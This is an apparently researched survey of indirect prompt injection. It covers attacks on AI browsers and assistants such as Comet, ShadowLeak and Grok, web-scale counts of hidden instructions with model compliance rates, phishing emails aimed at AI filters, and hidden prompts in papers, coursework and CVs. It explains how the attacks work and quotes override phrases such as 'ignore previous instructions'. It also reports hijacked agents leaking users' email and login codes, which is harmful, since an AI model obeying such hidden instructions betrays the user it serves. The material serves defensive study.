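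An AI browser can use every website where its user is logged in. In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib report that in July 2025 an attacker could exploit this access in Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity. In their demonstration, a user opened a Reddit discussion and clicked a button to summarise the page. One comment contained instructions behind a spoiler tag, which conceals text until a reader chooses to see it. Without further action from the user, Comet looked up the user's email address, requested a login code for the user's Perplexity account, read the code in the user's Gmail, and posted the address and code in a reply to the comment. The attacker could then take over the account.

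Browsers have long enforced a *same-origin policy*, which stops one site from reading another's data. For example, code from a Reddit page cannot read a Gmail page in the next tab. The policy did not stop Comet's assistant because the assistant moved between sites with the user's own access, rather than running as code from Reddit. The data left through an ordinary public comment, which a list of approved image servers would not have stopped either.

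Perplexity made a first change two days after the report, but a retest the next day showed it was incomplete. The flaw appeared to be fixed by 13 August, and Chaikin and Sahib published a week later. They then added a note that Comet was still not fully protected against this kind of attack. Perplexity's head of communications, quoted in PPC Land's *comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*, said, "This vulnerability is fixed." Both statements could be true if Perplexity meant the attack in the demonstration and Chaikin and Sahib meant close variants of it.

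Chaikin and Sahib's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* described two variants in October. Comet lets users take a screenshot and ask about it, and it passed text too faint for a person to notice from the image to its language model. Fellou, another AI browser, had some resistance to instructions in hidden text but not to those in visible text, and the user only had to ask it to go to the page for the attack to work. Willison (2025) noted that it was unclear whether either company had fixed its flaw.

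An attacker can also misuse a browser assistant without injecting any text. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes research by Manifold Security on Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension. The extension started certain built-in tasks after a click without checking that the user had made it, so another extension could fake a click and have Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. Manifold rated the flaw as high severity, and as critical for users who had allowed Claude to act without asking. A conventional check could fix this older kind of confused deputy flaw, but even perfect resistance to prompt injection in the model would not.

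### Assistants for research, documents and calendars

ShadowLeak was a flaw in Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that runs long web searches and can read a user's Gmail. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes an attack in which an email with hidden instructions made the agent find sensitive messages and open a web address that contained their contents. The request came from the agent's servers, so it might not appear in the user's browser or in an employer's monitoring of its computers. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and a fix followed in early August. There was no evidence of a campaign against real victims.

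SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (August 2026) reported that a web page could make the assistant Grok send a user's chats and other personal data to an attacker. The user only had to ask for a summary of the page. Rony Utevsky, a researcher at the security company Adversa, had disguised the page's instructions in a way that the model could undo. Filters typically inspect text as it stands, so the attack defeated the assumption that the filter and the model would find the same thing in the page. Grok's developer had known about the flaw since June, but Grok was still leaking data at the time of the report.

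PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes an attack on Rovo, an assistant that works with Jira, where teams track tasks, and Confluence, where they keep documents. PromptArmor got Rovo to send tickets and documents to an attacker's server without the user clicking anything. The leak bypassed the setting that restricts Rovo's web searches, which an administrator might reasonably have expected to keep data inside the organisation.

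Brodt and colleagues cite research on Google Assistant in which a calendar invitation carried the injection. The attack's possible effects included streaming video of the user without permission. Limiting the assistant's access to files would not have prevented that, because the video did not exist until the attack began.

The table compares the five leaks with the clearest accounts. What the user did was similar in all five, but how the data got out varied more.

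| Case | Private data within reach | Outside text | What the user did | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Work email, files and chats | Email | Asked a work question | Image that the browser loaded |
| ReLeak | Work email, files and chats | Email | Made an ordinary request | Image, file link or code |
| Comet | Sites where the user was logged in | Reddit comment | Clicked to summarise the page | Public reply on Reddit |
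| ShadowLeak | Gmail inbox | Email | Used Deep Research with Gmail connected | Web address that the agent opened |
| Grok | Chats and other personal data | Web page | Asked for a summary | Web address under the attacker's control |

### Coding agents

A coding agent reads web pages, emails and the output of other programs. It can often run commands too, so a successful injection may let an attacker run code on the user's computer.

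The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports a December 2026 case in which the injected text came from a large company, the Chinese computing services provider Alibaba Cloud. A developer had an agent run the company's official command-line tool. After about an hour of normal use, some requests returned a long English text for the agent instead of an answer. The text was a request for the computer's login name and public internet address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's task, instructions and tools, none of which the cloud queries needed.

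Alibaba Cloud said that the text was a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and that it would use any details only for security. It promised to stop using prompts as countermeasures. The company blamed a high rate of requests, but the developer got the same text from a single request that carried the tool's identifier. One other user could not reproduce the behaviour.

The developer confirmed that the connection had a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's domain. A certificate shows who sent a reply, but it gives an agent no reason to obey the reply. The developer handed over nothing, and no evidence has emerged that any agent did. The case shows that a company sent injections to a customer's agent in normal use, but not that they worked.

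The security company Check Point found Haiou, a bundle for jailbreaking OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, according to *Hidden AI instructions could create a new enterprise security risk* (Drimel, 2026). The bundle also rewrites the agent's trusted instructions so that Codex advertises another company's AI service, and the change persists. Check Point calls this "prompt adware". The attack needs only users who will install the bundle, without access to private data or a way to send data out.

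### What a disclosure can prove

A disclosure proves that an attack worked on one version of a product. It doesn't give a success rate, because researchers publish the attack that worked and rarely count the ones that failed. Outsiders also can't measure the rate once a hosted service has been fixed, because the fix replaces the vulnerable version for everyone at once, as Microsoft's fix for the EchoLeak flaw did.

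Collecting more reports does not show what share of AI products have these flaws. Brodt and colleagues analysed 36 studies and incidents, but they chose prominent ones. Chu's survey covers 116 papers, but Chu acknowledges that the search systematically excluded vendors' advisories, red-team reports and talks at hacker conferences, where many product flaws first appear.

Many of the researchers also had a commercial interest. Ravia's report ends with an offer of Aim's own protection against the type of flaw it describes. Chaikin and Sahib work for Brave, which makes a competing browser and was developing a similar assistant when it tested Comet. These interests are a better reason to doubt claims that an attack was the first of its kind than to doubt that the attacks worked, especially where the vendor confirmed the flaw by fixing it. Ravia calls EchoLeak the first practical attack on a language-model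 application that adversaries could weaponise, whereas Willison saw a variant of something familiar. Reddy and Gujral call it the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. It affected a real product, but they report no evidence that anyone used it outside research.

News coverage can make research demonstrations sound like real attacks. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, covered ReLeak under a headline about a "campaign" that "looks to steal data from victims". ReLeak was a set of demonstrations by security researchers, and Microsoft had already fixed all three flaws.

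Severity scores, which rate how serious a flaw is rather than how likely anyone is to exploit it, are also disputed. Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10, which counts as critical. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the US government's National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, which counts as high. Both Microsoft and the database described a flaw that an attacker could reach over a network without privileges or any action by the user.

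No real victims of EchoLeak, ReLeak or ShadowLeak are publicly known. That is less reassuring than it would be for an ordinary break-in, because these attacks leave victims little evidence to find. Aim's researchers could keep Copilot from citing their email in its answer, and the ShadowLeak request did not have to pass through the victim's computer. The vendor has the most complete records of what its assistant read and sent, so the public largely has to trust the vendor when it says nobody exploited the flaw.

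## Hidden instructions found on websites and in email

Outsiders can see little of what a hosted assistant has read, but anyone can search a saved copy of the public web. The most detailed search so far, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* by Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, found 15,387 instructions for AI systems on 11,722 pages. Site owners had placed most of them, often to deter programs that copy web pages for AI companies. Thirteen were attempts to obtain confidential information. The researchers tested a sample of the instructions on 13 models, which followed them in fewer than 2% of trials. Nobody has published a comparable search of email, but security companies have found hidden instructions in clearly criminal emails.

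### Searching 1.2 billion addresses

Khodayari and colleagues mainly used Common Crawl, a public archive that saves billions of web pages a month. They processed about half of the October 2025 release, which gave them 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts. A host is a named server, such as www.example.org, and usually corresponds to one website. Common Crawl discovers pages through links and site listings, so it can miss servers that nothing links to. The researchers also queried Censys and Shodan, which scan the internet for connected machines, to find some of these servers.

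Running a language model over so many pages would have cost too much, so the researchers searched for 3,963 phrases. They started with wordings from earlier research and industry reports, such as "ignore previous instructions", and swapped in other verbs and nouns. Two reviewers checked the 31,206 matches, judging near-identical cases as a group, and rejected about half. A tutorial on prompt injection, for example, contains the same phrases as an attack but does not address a model. The reviewers accepted every match in an HTTP header, because a standard header would not contain such phrases.

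Only the Common Crawl figures measure how common the practice is, because Censys and Shodan returned only pages that already matched a phrase. In Common Crawl, the researchers confirmed 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000. An agent that opened pages at random would very rarely encounter one, although the paper calls the practice widespread.

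The results depend on whether pages or hosts are counted. In the combined data, 83% of the affected pages came from Common Crawl, while 83% of the affected hosts appeared in Censys. Half of the affected hosts carry the same template, an instruction for a model to repeat a fixed phrase indefinitely. Another template appears 1,463 times on just two hosts. Only 54 templates account for 95% of the instances. Many instances are probably copies of one sentence that a site's software repeats on every page, so the 15,387 instances may be the work of far fewer people.

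Site operators had placed 81% of the instructions found in Common Crawl on their own sites. Another 18% were in material supplied by others, such as job adverts and marketplace listings, and fewer than 2% were in users' comments. The Comet demonstration began with a Reddit comment, so instructions in comments can work, but they are rare in this data.

### Where the instructions are

A little over half of the instructions, 7,887, were in HTTP headers. Another 4,608 were in ordinary page elements and 1,996 in structured data, the machine-readable details that many pages include for search engines. The rest were in comments and metadata.

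In January 2026 the researchers opened the pages that had instructions in ordinary page elements, to check what a visitor would see. Styling hid 2,703 of these instructions and left 236 visible. Nearly all the others were no longer on the page. The most common way to hide text was to give it almost the same colour as the background. The researchers counted text as hidden this way if its contrast ratio was below 4.5, the minimum that accessibility guidelines set for ordinary text, so some of these instructions may have been faint but legible. They estimated that about 87% of all the instructions were invisible.

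An instruction's location determines which applications can receive it. Headers and comments hold 56% of the instructions. An extractor that keeps only the page's text, like the one in Saxton's test, would drop these, but a crawler that stores the server's whole response would keep them. A header therefore suits a message to crawlers much better than an attack on somebody's browser assistant.

Many of the instructions had been online for a long time. Where the Internet Archive had an older copy of a Common Crawl page, 93% of the copies from three months earlier already contained an injection, as did 66% of those from a year earlier. These figures cover only pages that still had an instruction in October 2025, so they don't show how many earlier instructions had disappeared. About a third of the instructions in ordinary page elements were gone by January 2026, some when the listings they were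 in expired.

### What the instructions are for

The table shows the aims that Khodayari and colleagues identified. One instruction can have several aims, so the columns add up to more than the totals.

| Aim | Instances | Pages | Hosts | Typical instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption | 8,894 | 7,311 | 1,864 | Return random numbers instead of doing the task |
| Data protection | 4,093 | 3,358 | 1,795 | Do not reuse personal details or train on the text |
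| Bot detection | 3,096 | 2,356 | 245 | Include a telltale phrase in the reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 1,460 | 121 | Drop the current task and do something else |
| Promotion | 1,521 | 1,257 | 139 | Praise a product or cite the page as the authority |
| Exfiltration | 13 | 10 | 10 | Reveal the system prompt or a secret key |

The researchers class disruption as offensive and data protection as defensive, but the two overlap heavily. Of the 2,042 hosts, 1,864 have disruptive instructions and 1,795 have data-protection instructions, so at least 1,617 have both. A site owner who tells a scraper to return random numbers is probably trying to spoil the copied data. One example in the paper pairs this instruction with a statement that anyone who trains a model on the site gives up their own intellectual property.

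Some hidden instructions are traps for detecting bots. A job advert might contain a hidden request to begin the application with a certain phrase. An applicant who reads the advert in a browser doesn't see the request, but an automated applicant may follow it and reveal itself. Other traps tell an agent to visit a web address where the site's owner can record the visit.

Nine of the 13 exfiltration attempts targeted the system prompt, and only four targeted secrets such as login keys. The researchers also found 157 instructions containing commands, some of which would delete files or database tables if an agent ran them.

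Ninety-nine percent of the instructions told the model to abandon its current task. The figure is this high partly because the search looked for phrases that do so. It could easily have missed an instruction that asked a model to mention a product without telling it to ignore anything.

### How often models complied

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 differently worded instructions, each in a page that contained it. They gave 13 models every page in four formats, asked for a summary each time, and checked all 5,200 answers by hand. *Plain text* contains only the words left after a program strips the HTML. *HTML* keeps the source code, including tags and comments. A *raw response* adds the headers to the HTML. A *snapshot* is a structured description of the page as a browser renders it.

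| Format | Model followed the instruction | Trial ended in an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models, with up to 8 billion parameters, followed the instruction in 8.0% of the plain-text trials, and the other groups did so in 2.4 to 3.4%. The two commercial models tested, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini, followed it in 0.6% of trials across all formats.

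The researchers attribute the difference between formats to clues in the HTML that are missing from plain text, such as a comment tag or styling that hides text.

The errors occurred because some pages were too long for some models, and a model that produces no summary can't follow an instruction. These errors explain little of the difference, since counting only completed trials raises the rate for HTML from 1.1% to about 1.4%, still well below the rate for plain text. Length may also matter because an instruction makes up a much smaller part of a long HTML file than of a short text.

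It is also unclear how many of the 100 instructions reached the model in each format. A snapshot may leave out elements that the browser doesn't display, so the model may not have received instructions hidden in them. Plain text leaves out headers and comments. If the sample included instructions from those places, the models followed more than 3.9% of the instructions they received as plain text.

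The commercial models pointed out the injection in 25% of trials and the small models in 5%. In six trials, a model warned about the instruction but followed it anyway, for example by switching to German. An application that relies on such warnings would therefore need to block the model's answer as well as display the warning.

### What security companies found

In April 2026, Google published *AI threats in the wild*, which describes a search for hidden instructions in several monthly Common Crawl releases. Google first looked for known phrases, then had its Gemini model judge whether each passage seemed out of place, and finally had people review the results. Many of the instructions were pranks, such as a demand that the assistant change its tone. Some site owners wanted summaries to include useful context, some wanted their business to rank above others, and some wanted to keep AI agents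 away, including one who directed agents to a page that never finishes loading.

Google found only a small number of attempts to steal data, and these were crude. It saw little use of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. It also found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not give the underlying count, so the increase could be a few dozen pages or several thousand.

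Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, was more alarmed. Its *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026) describes 22 techniques observed on live websites and concludes that attackers are actively using indirect injection. Its main case is a page that used a fake discount and fake comments to sell military-style glasses. The page contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI advert checker approve it. Whoever wrote the page had labelled attempts by method in the source code, perhaps to track which ones got through. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked on an advert checker in actual use.

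Unit 42 rates severity by what the attacker intended, since it can seldom tell whether an attack succeeded. It rates a command to delete a database as critical even if no agent that reads the page could run it. Google examined similar deletion commands and thought them unlikely to work. Much of the difference in tone between the two reports comes from Unit 42's choice to rate intent. Unit 42 also tells AI agents, in a visible note at the start of its report, to treat the examples as educational and not to follow them.

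A third report, Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, from the security company Forcepoint, describes ten live sites. One had an HTML comment containing an instruction to send $5,000 through PayPal, and another used metadata to steer agents towards a donation link. Sewani considers the technique "actively weaponized" and suspects organised tooling because similar wording recurs across sites.

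Some of the ten look more like jokes. One calls for a poem about corn, another for repeated mentions of cows, and a third is labeled "AI funnies", which Sewani interprets as a disguise. Another page tells the model to send users to a particular website and then stop. Sewani calls this one of the most widely deployed techniques. Khodayari and colleagues recorded a template with both instructions 1,262 times, but all on a single host.

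Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covered the Google and Forcepoint reports together and described the open web as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for agents. The 32% increase Google reported supports the claim that these traps are becoming more common, but at one page in 124,000, they are still rare.

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* provides better evidence of criminal intent. In July 2026 the company described two campaigns that used sites impersonating legitimate services. *Hidden Web Prompts Trick AI Agents Into Sending Money* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the first targeted coding assistants with documentation for a fake Python library and hidden instructions meant to obtain a payment. SC Media reports that Zscaler traced the site to a GitHub account with ten repositories for similar sites, which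 sought small payments to settle copyright disputes or download market analyses. The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, but failed.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports that both campaigns manipulated search rankings to make agents more likely to find the sites. Chang and colleagues had shown that most ordinary injections fail at the retrieval stage. The attackers were evidently trying to overcome this obstacle, which a site owner who adds a joke to a header has no reason to do.

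### Instructions in phishing email

A phishing email tricks its recipient into giving up a password, opening a harmful file or paying a false invoice. It often has to get past a security filter first, and many filters now use AI. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes a fake Booking.com invoice from September 2025 that contained hidden instructions for a language model to classify the message as benign. In *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, Scholten and Filar (2026) report that almost all the injections their company, Sublime Security, had seen by June 2026 were attempts to get a benign verdict.

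Most of these attempts contain no instructions. Bertiger and Wescott, also of Sublime Security, describe a fake cloud storage notice in which the sender had hidden text from a genuine Adidas newsletter. Another message contained a passage from a romance novel in nearly the same colour as its background. The senders hoped the harmless words would outweigh the suspicious ones when a filter judged the whole message. Bertiger and Wescott call this indirect prompt injection, but they found explicit commands to override a model's instructions in less than 1% of cases.

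OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026) reports that the email security company Barracuda found over a million phishing emails with hidden harmless text. This figure counts padded messages, so it isn't comparable to the 15,387 instructions found on websites. Padding also doesn't always work. Wescott told IT Brew about seeing a few dozen unique cases in one week, but added, "We did not see it work".

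In October 2026, researchers described emails with hidden instructions for the recipient's assistant. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports on a sample that Barracuda analysed, which looked like internal correspondence and came with a locked attachment and its password. If the recipient overlooked the message, the hidden text could make an assistant describe it as urgent in an inbox summary. Barracuda also described an invoice email whose hidden text told the assistant to add a false priority task to change a supplier's bank details. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

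A second campaign appeared on 22 October, and Sublime Security published an account of it four days later. According to *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026), the emails went mainly to financial controllers and contained invoices for about $88,000 from a supposed cybersecurity company. The senders posed as the target organisation's founders or chief executive, invented earlier replies and offered a 10% discount that was about to expire. They also included an instruction for any AI agent that read the email, written in tiny white text using Unicode tag characters, which software can process as text but a screen does not display.

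Criminals also use invisible characters that contain no hidden instructions. Kochavi and Wolstencroft (2026) found them in phishing emails, where they kept filters from recognizing words (*ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion*). Finding such characters in an email therefore doesn't prove that the sender was targeting an AI assistant.

In both October campaigns, the attackers added a hidden instruction to an ordinary fraud that could succeed without it. Adding one takes almost no effort, so attackers may do it even if it rarely works. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are developing tools for this purpose. But the security specialist Steve Wilson, quoted by ReversingLabs, has seen no evidence that injection has become a routine, large-scale technique in email.

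### Why the counts differ

These reports are based on searches of different places for different things, so they contradict one another less than their headlines suggest. Khodayari and colleagues searched an archive of public pages, as did Google. Unit 42 and Forcepoint drew on their own monitoring, which finds interesting cases but doesn't show what share of pages contain hidden instructions. Sublime Security and Barracuda see the email that reaches their products.

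Any search that starts from a list of phrases misses instructions that are worded differently. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that their search could miss text in images or in languages other than English, and they call their result a lower bound. Phrase searches also miss encoded instructions. The one in the October invoice email was in tag characters, so it would not have matched a list of ordinary English phrases. Some of the attempts on the page that Unit 42 studied were in code that the browser assembles only after the page loads, so they were not readable in the original HTML.

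Archives also leave out the places where an attacker might most want to put an instruction. Common Crawl contains no private email or company documents and, as Google points out, very little social media. A site can also show an injection only to visitors it identifies as AI agents and give the archive's crawler a clean page, which the researchers could not detect. Attackers who take such care are more likely to be serious, so the archive probably overrepresents jokes relative to competent attacks, though by how much is unknown.

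Finding an instruction doesn't show that any model has followed it, so Khodayari and colleagues ran their own trials. Unit 42, Forcepoint and Zscaler mostly infer the danger from what the instructions tell a model to do.

### Why laboratory rates are higher

In the trials with instructions from real websites, models complied 1.6% of the time. In the laboratory, plainly harmful instructions in skill files succeeded in up to 68% of runs. In *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, Gibney tested an email summariser without safeguards, and the injection worked every time. The rate in Gray Swan's competition on indirect injection was closer to the real-website rate, at 0.5 to 8.5%, including failed drafts.

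The biggest difference is probably how much effort went into each attack. Participants in the competition revised their text until something worked, whereas most instructions on websites are copies of a few templates. Many had been online for a year or more, and the people who wrote them may never have tested them on any model. The templates also use the best-known phrases, which models are most likely to recognise.

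The task also affects whether an injection succeeds. Laboratory researchers write an injection for an agent that can carry it out, but Khodayari and colleagues asked models to summarise pages, whatever the instruction on the page was for. A summariser without tools can't delete files, so a deletion command could not succeed in these trials. An instruction meant for automated job applicants may not apply to a model writing a summary. Some instructions made absurd demands, such as printing one word five million times. A model that disregards any of these may still follow a plausible request to alter the summary.

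For the same reasons, neither rate can replace the other. A developer who cites the 1.6% rate as proof that an email agent is safe assumes that future attackers will be as careless as the people who wrote these templates.

The website figures allow a rough estimate of how often an agent might follow an instruction while reading pages at random. If one page in 124,000 carries an instruction and the agent follows 3.9% of them, it would follow one for every 3.2 million pages it read. At 1,000 pages a day, that would take nearly nine years. A million such agents would follow about 300 instructions a day in total, most of them requests for random numbers or other nonsense.

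This estimate could be well off in either direction. The 3.9% gives every distinct wording equal weight, although the most common template alone accounts for 23% of the instances. Many of the instructions are in headers, which most assistants never receive. Agents also don't read pages at random, but open what a search engine ranks highly and what arrives in their user's inbox. Zscaler, Barracuda and Sublime Security found people trying to make money in those two places.

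## Hidden instructions in papers, CVs and coursework

Researchers, job applicants and litigants have put hidden instructions in documents they submitted under their own names, in case the person judging the document gave it to an AI. Conference organisers and teachers also hide instructions in the documents they give out, to catch people who pass the work to an AI.

### Manuscripts that asked for praise

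Many journals and conferences forbid peer reviewers, the researchers who judge a manuscript before it is accepted, to use AI. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia's *Positive review only* (2025) reported hidden requests for a good review in 17 preprints, which are manuscripts posted online before peer review. The papers came from 14 institutions in eight countries and were mostly in computer science. One described by Smithsonian Magazine had white text at the end of its abstract that told AI reviewers to disregard earlier instructions and be positive. Nature counted 18 such papers. The Guardian's *Scientists reportedly hiding AI text prompts in academic papers* traced the idea to a November 2024 social media post in which a research scientist at the chip company Nvidia suggested it as protection against harsh AI-written reviews.

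The authors disagreed about whether they had done anything wrong. According to The Decoder's *Researchers hide prompts in scientific papers to sway AI-powered peer review*, a professor at KAIST in South Korea called hiding prompts unacceptable and planned to withdraw a paper. A professor at Waseda University in Japan defended it as a way to counter lazy reviewers who use AI against the rules.

*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* rejects the claim that the prompts were traps for reviewers who used AI, because the instructions consistently served the authors' own interests. They would also have made poor traps, since a favourable review looks much the same whether a person or a model wrote it and so would not have shown an author whether the reviewer had used AI.

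That month, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) added a statement to its *Publication Ethics* that classes a hidden request for a favourable review as scientific misconduct. This applies even though ICML's reviewers were not supposed to use AI, just as offering a bribe is misconduct even though reviewers are not supposed to accept one. The statement explicitly permits hidden prompts that detect AI use by reviewers. The organisers found a handful of hidden requests for favourable reviews in papers they had already accepted. They reported the authors to the conference's board but did not reject the papers, because the conference was about a week away.

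Authors continued to hide instructions in their papers. Retraction Watch's *Give this paper a good review* (November 2026) described a case found by Nick Brown, who looks for misconduct in research. Brown searched a preprint for the word "Ignore" and found a tiny text box in a figure, the same colour as the graph behind it. The text box contained an instruction to write a "balanced but ultimately good review", which would look less suspicious than pure praise. The version published in a biomedical engineering journal did not include the text box, but the publisher still retracted the paper.

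### How much hidden text changes an AI review

In *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, Keuper (2025) had ten models review 1,000 papers submitted to a machine learning conference in 2024. Each model reviewed the papers unaltered, then with a short text in front that called the paper good and asked for high scores, and with one that called it bad and asked for low scores. The table gives the share of papers that six of the models rated as borderline acceptable or better. Human reviewers gave such ratings 43% of the time.

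| Model | No injection | Request for praise | Request for criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral Medium | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Ministral 8B | 89% | 90% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14% | 17% | 13% |

The request for criticism shows most clearly how easily the injected text could control a review, but no author would hide such a request. The request for praise often made little difference because the reviews were already favorable. Without it, Gemini 2.5 Pro approved of 94% of the papers, even though it had been told that the conference accepted fewer than a quarter. Neither text had much effect on Llama and two other models, but more than half the time these models gave ratings that were not on the review form. Keuper speculates that models that follow instructions precisely are easier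 to manipulate.

Other experiments also found that hidden requests for praise added little. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), a request for a positive review raised the average rating of 1,441 papers by about 0.35, to 7.21. Repeating the request made almost no difference. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested GPT-4o with prompts that authors had actually used. The model still mentioned weaknesses, and it would have given a high rating without the prompt.

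Whether hidden text reaches the model also depends on the reviewer's software. Keuper found that ChatGPT's website passed white and tiny text from a PDF to the model, but Gemini's did not, apparently because it processed each page as an image.

An author can influence an AI reviewer without hiding text in the paper. Gal (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, had software reword abstracts without changing the science. Ratings rose by an average of 1.31 points out of 10 with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini. The rewording took about five minutes and cost about $1 for a ten-page paper. A conference that searches for white text will not find this rewording, which is also hard to tell from ordinary editing.

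### ICML's trap for reviewers

For its 2026 conference, ICML let some reviewers use AI to understand papers and polish their writing, and banned it entirely for others. In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) explain how the organisers enforced the ban. The organisers hid an instruction in every paper's PDF that told a model to include two phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000, then searched the reviews for them.

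The organisers found both phrases in 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. They deleted the reviews and removed 51 people who had used AI in more than half of their reviews. Many reviewers were also authors, who must review for the conference if they want it to consider their own papers. The organisers rejected 497 papers because the 398 authors reviewing on behalf of those papers had broken the ban.

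The method comes from Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*. Software that looks for typical AI style can repeatedly accuse an honest person who writes that way. A random phrase avoids this problem because the draw doesn't depend on how anyone writes. If an honest review contained eight of the 170,000 phrases, the chance that both phrases drawn for that paper were among the eight would be about 1 in 500 million. Across the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban, the chance of any false match would be about 1 in 10,000, the same figure the organisers calculated. A person also checked every match, in case a reviewer had noticed the instruction and was only mentioning it.

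The trap missed most of the AI use. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports an anonymous survey of reviewers, conducted in July 2026 after the review process had ended, which left out those who had been caught. Of 732 respondents under the ban, 165 (22.5%) admitted using AI. The trap caught roughly 4.5% of the about 11,300 reviewers under the ban. It could catch reviewers only if they uploaded the PDF and pasted the model's answer into the review. Across both groups of reviewers, the most common uses were polishing text and understanding the paper, which would often leave no trace.

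Several survey respondents praised the trap but called it "already obsolete", because reviewers and newer models could get round it. Most models the organisers tested before the deadline followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. As developers make their models better at resisting injections, such traps will catch fewer people.

### The objections at NeurIPS

NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, also hid instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers in 2026. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Sören Auer converted a paper to Word format and saw the hidden text. Auer assumed the authors had put it there and at first rejected their paper. Auer withdrew the accusation only after finding similar text in a second paper and reading a discussion online. The organisers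 said they were telling reviewers who noticed the prompts not to penalise the papers, but this could help only reviewers who contacted them.

Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed and in the conference's copy of her own. One of the telltale phrases was "The claims of the paper", which an honest reviewer might easily write. If NeurIPS used the same few phrases throughout, ICML's calculation would not apply, because it depends on a separate random draw for each paper. The organisers declined to discuss the details, saying that doing so would make the method less effective.

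### Traps in coursework

Teachers used hidden instructions before the conferences did, placing them in essay questions. In 2024, Newsweek described a popular video about the "Trojan horse", a sentence in tiny white type inside an essay question. A student who copies the question into ChatGPT also copies the hidden sentence, and the teacher then checks the essay for the effects of that sentence. According to tbreak's *Professor Says Invisible AI Trap Caught 32 of 35 Students*, such a trap caught almost a whole class in 2026, though a student can defeat it by reading the question or the answer carefully. Some online job adverts contain similar traps for automated applicants.

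Arizona State University's *Outsmarting AI in the classroom* (2026) describes a more elaborate system, IntegrityShield, which makes small changes to an exam that steer AI systems towards recognisable answers. The university reports that the system identifies AI-assisted work with about 90% reliability.

Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, tested how assistants handle a hidden question instead of a hidden command. Howard prepared two PDFs of a school algebra quiz that looked identical on the page, each with five questions and an optional challenge. The second also contained a sixth question, a quadratic equation, in invisible text. Other invisible text instructed the assistant to identify itself, provide a cryptographic signature and write a phrase from the film *The Shining*. Howard gave each PDF to Claude and to Codex in a fresh session and asked for a complete answer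 sheet.

Both assistants answered only the visible questions on the first quiz and correctly solved the hidden sixth question on the second. Neither wrote the film phrase, provided a signature or identified itself. Claude noted that the sixth question was not on the printed page and included it "for completeness". Codex said it treated notes addressed to AI as content, not instructions, but it solved the question anyway. Howard ran each test only once, so the results don't give a failure rate, but they show that an assistant can recognise and refuse obvious commands and still let hidden text add to its task. The sixth question, unlike the request for a signature, looked like part of the work the user had requested.

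A student who submitted either answer sheet without reading it would reveal that an AI had done the quiz. But both assistants pointed out the extra question, so a student who read the answers could delete it.

### Job applications

Long before employers used language models, applicants hid keywords in their CVs to get past software that searched for particular skills. Estimates of the share of applicants who now hide text for AI range from 1% to 41%, mostly because they count different things.

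Duke University's *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* describes a study of 200,000 real CVs from the recruitment software company hireEZ, which found hidden injections in about 1%. More than 90% of those contained no explicit instruction. The narrower definition used for websites requires an instruction, and fewer than one CV in 1,000 would meet it. Hidden injections had become noticeably more common over the previous year or two.

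The Star (2025) reports that the staffing company ManpowerGroup finds hidden text in about 100,000 CVs a year, roughly 10% of those it scans with AI. These figures include hidden text of any kind. ManpowerGroup's head of AI told The Independent that the share across all CVs was probably a single-digit percentage.

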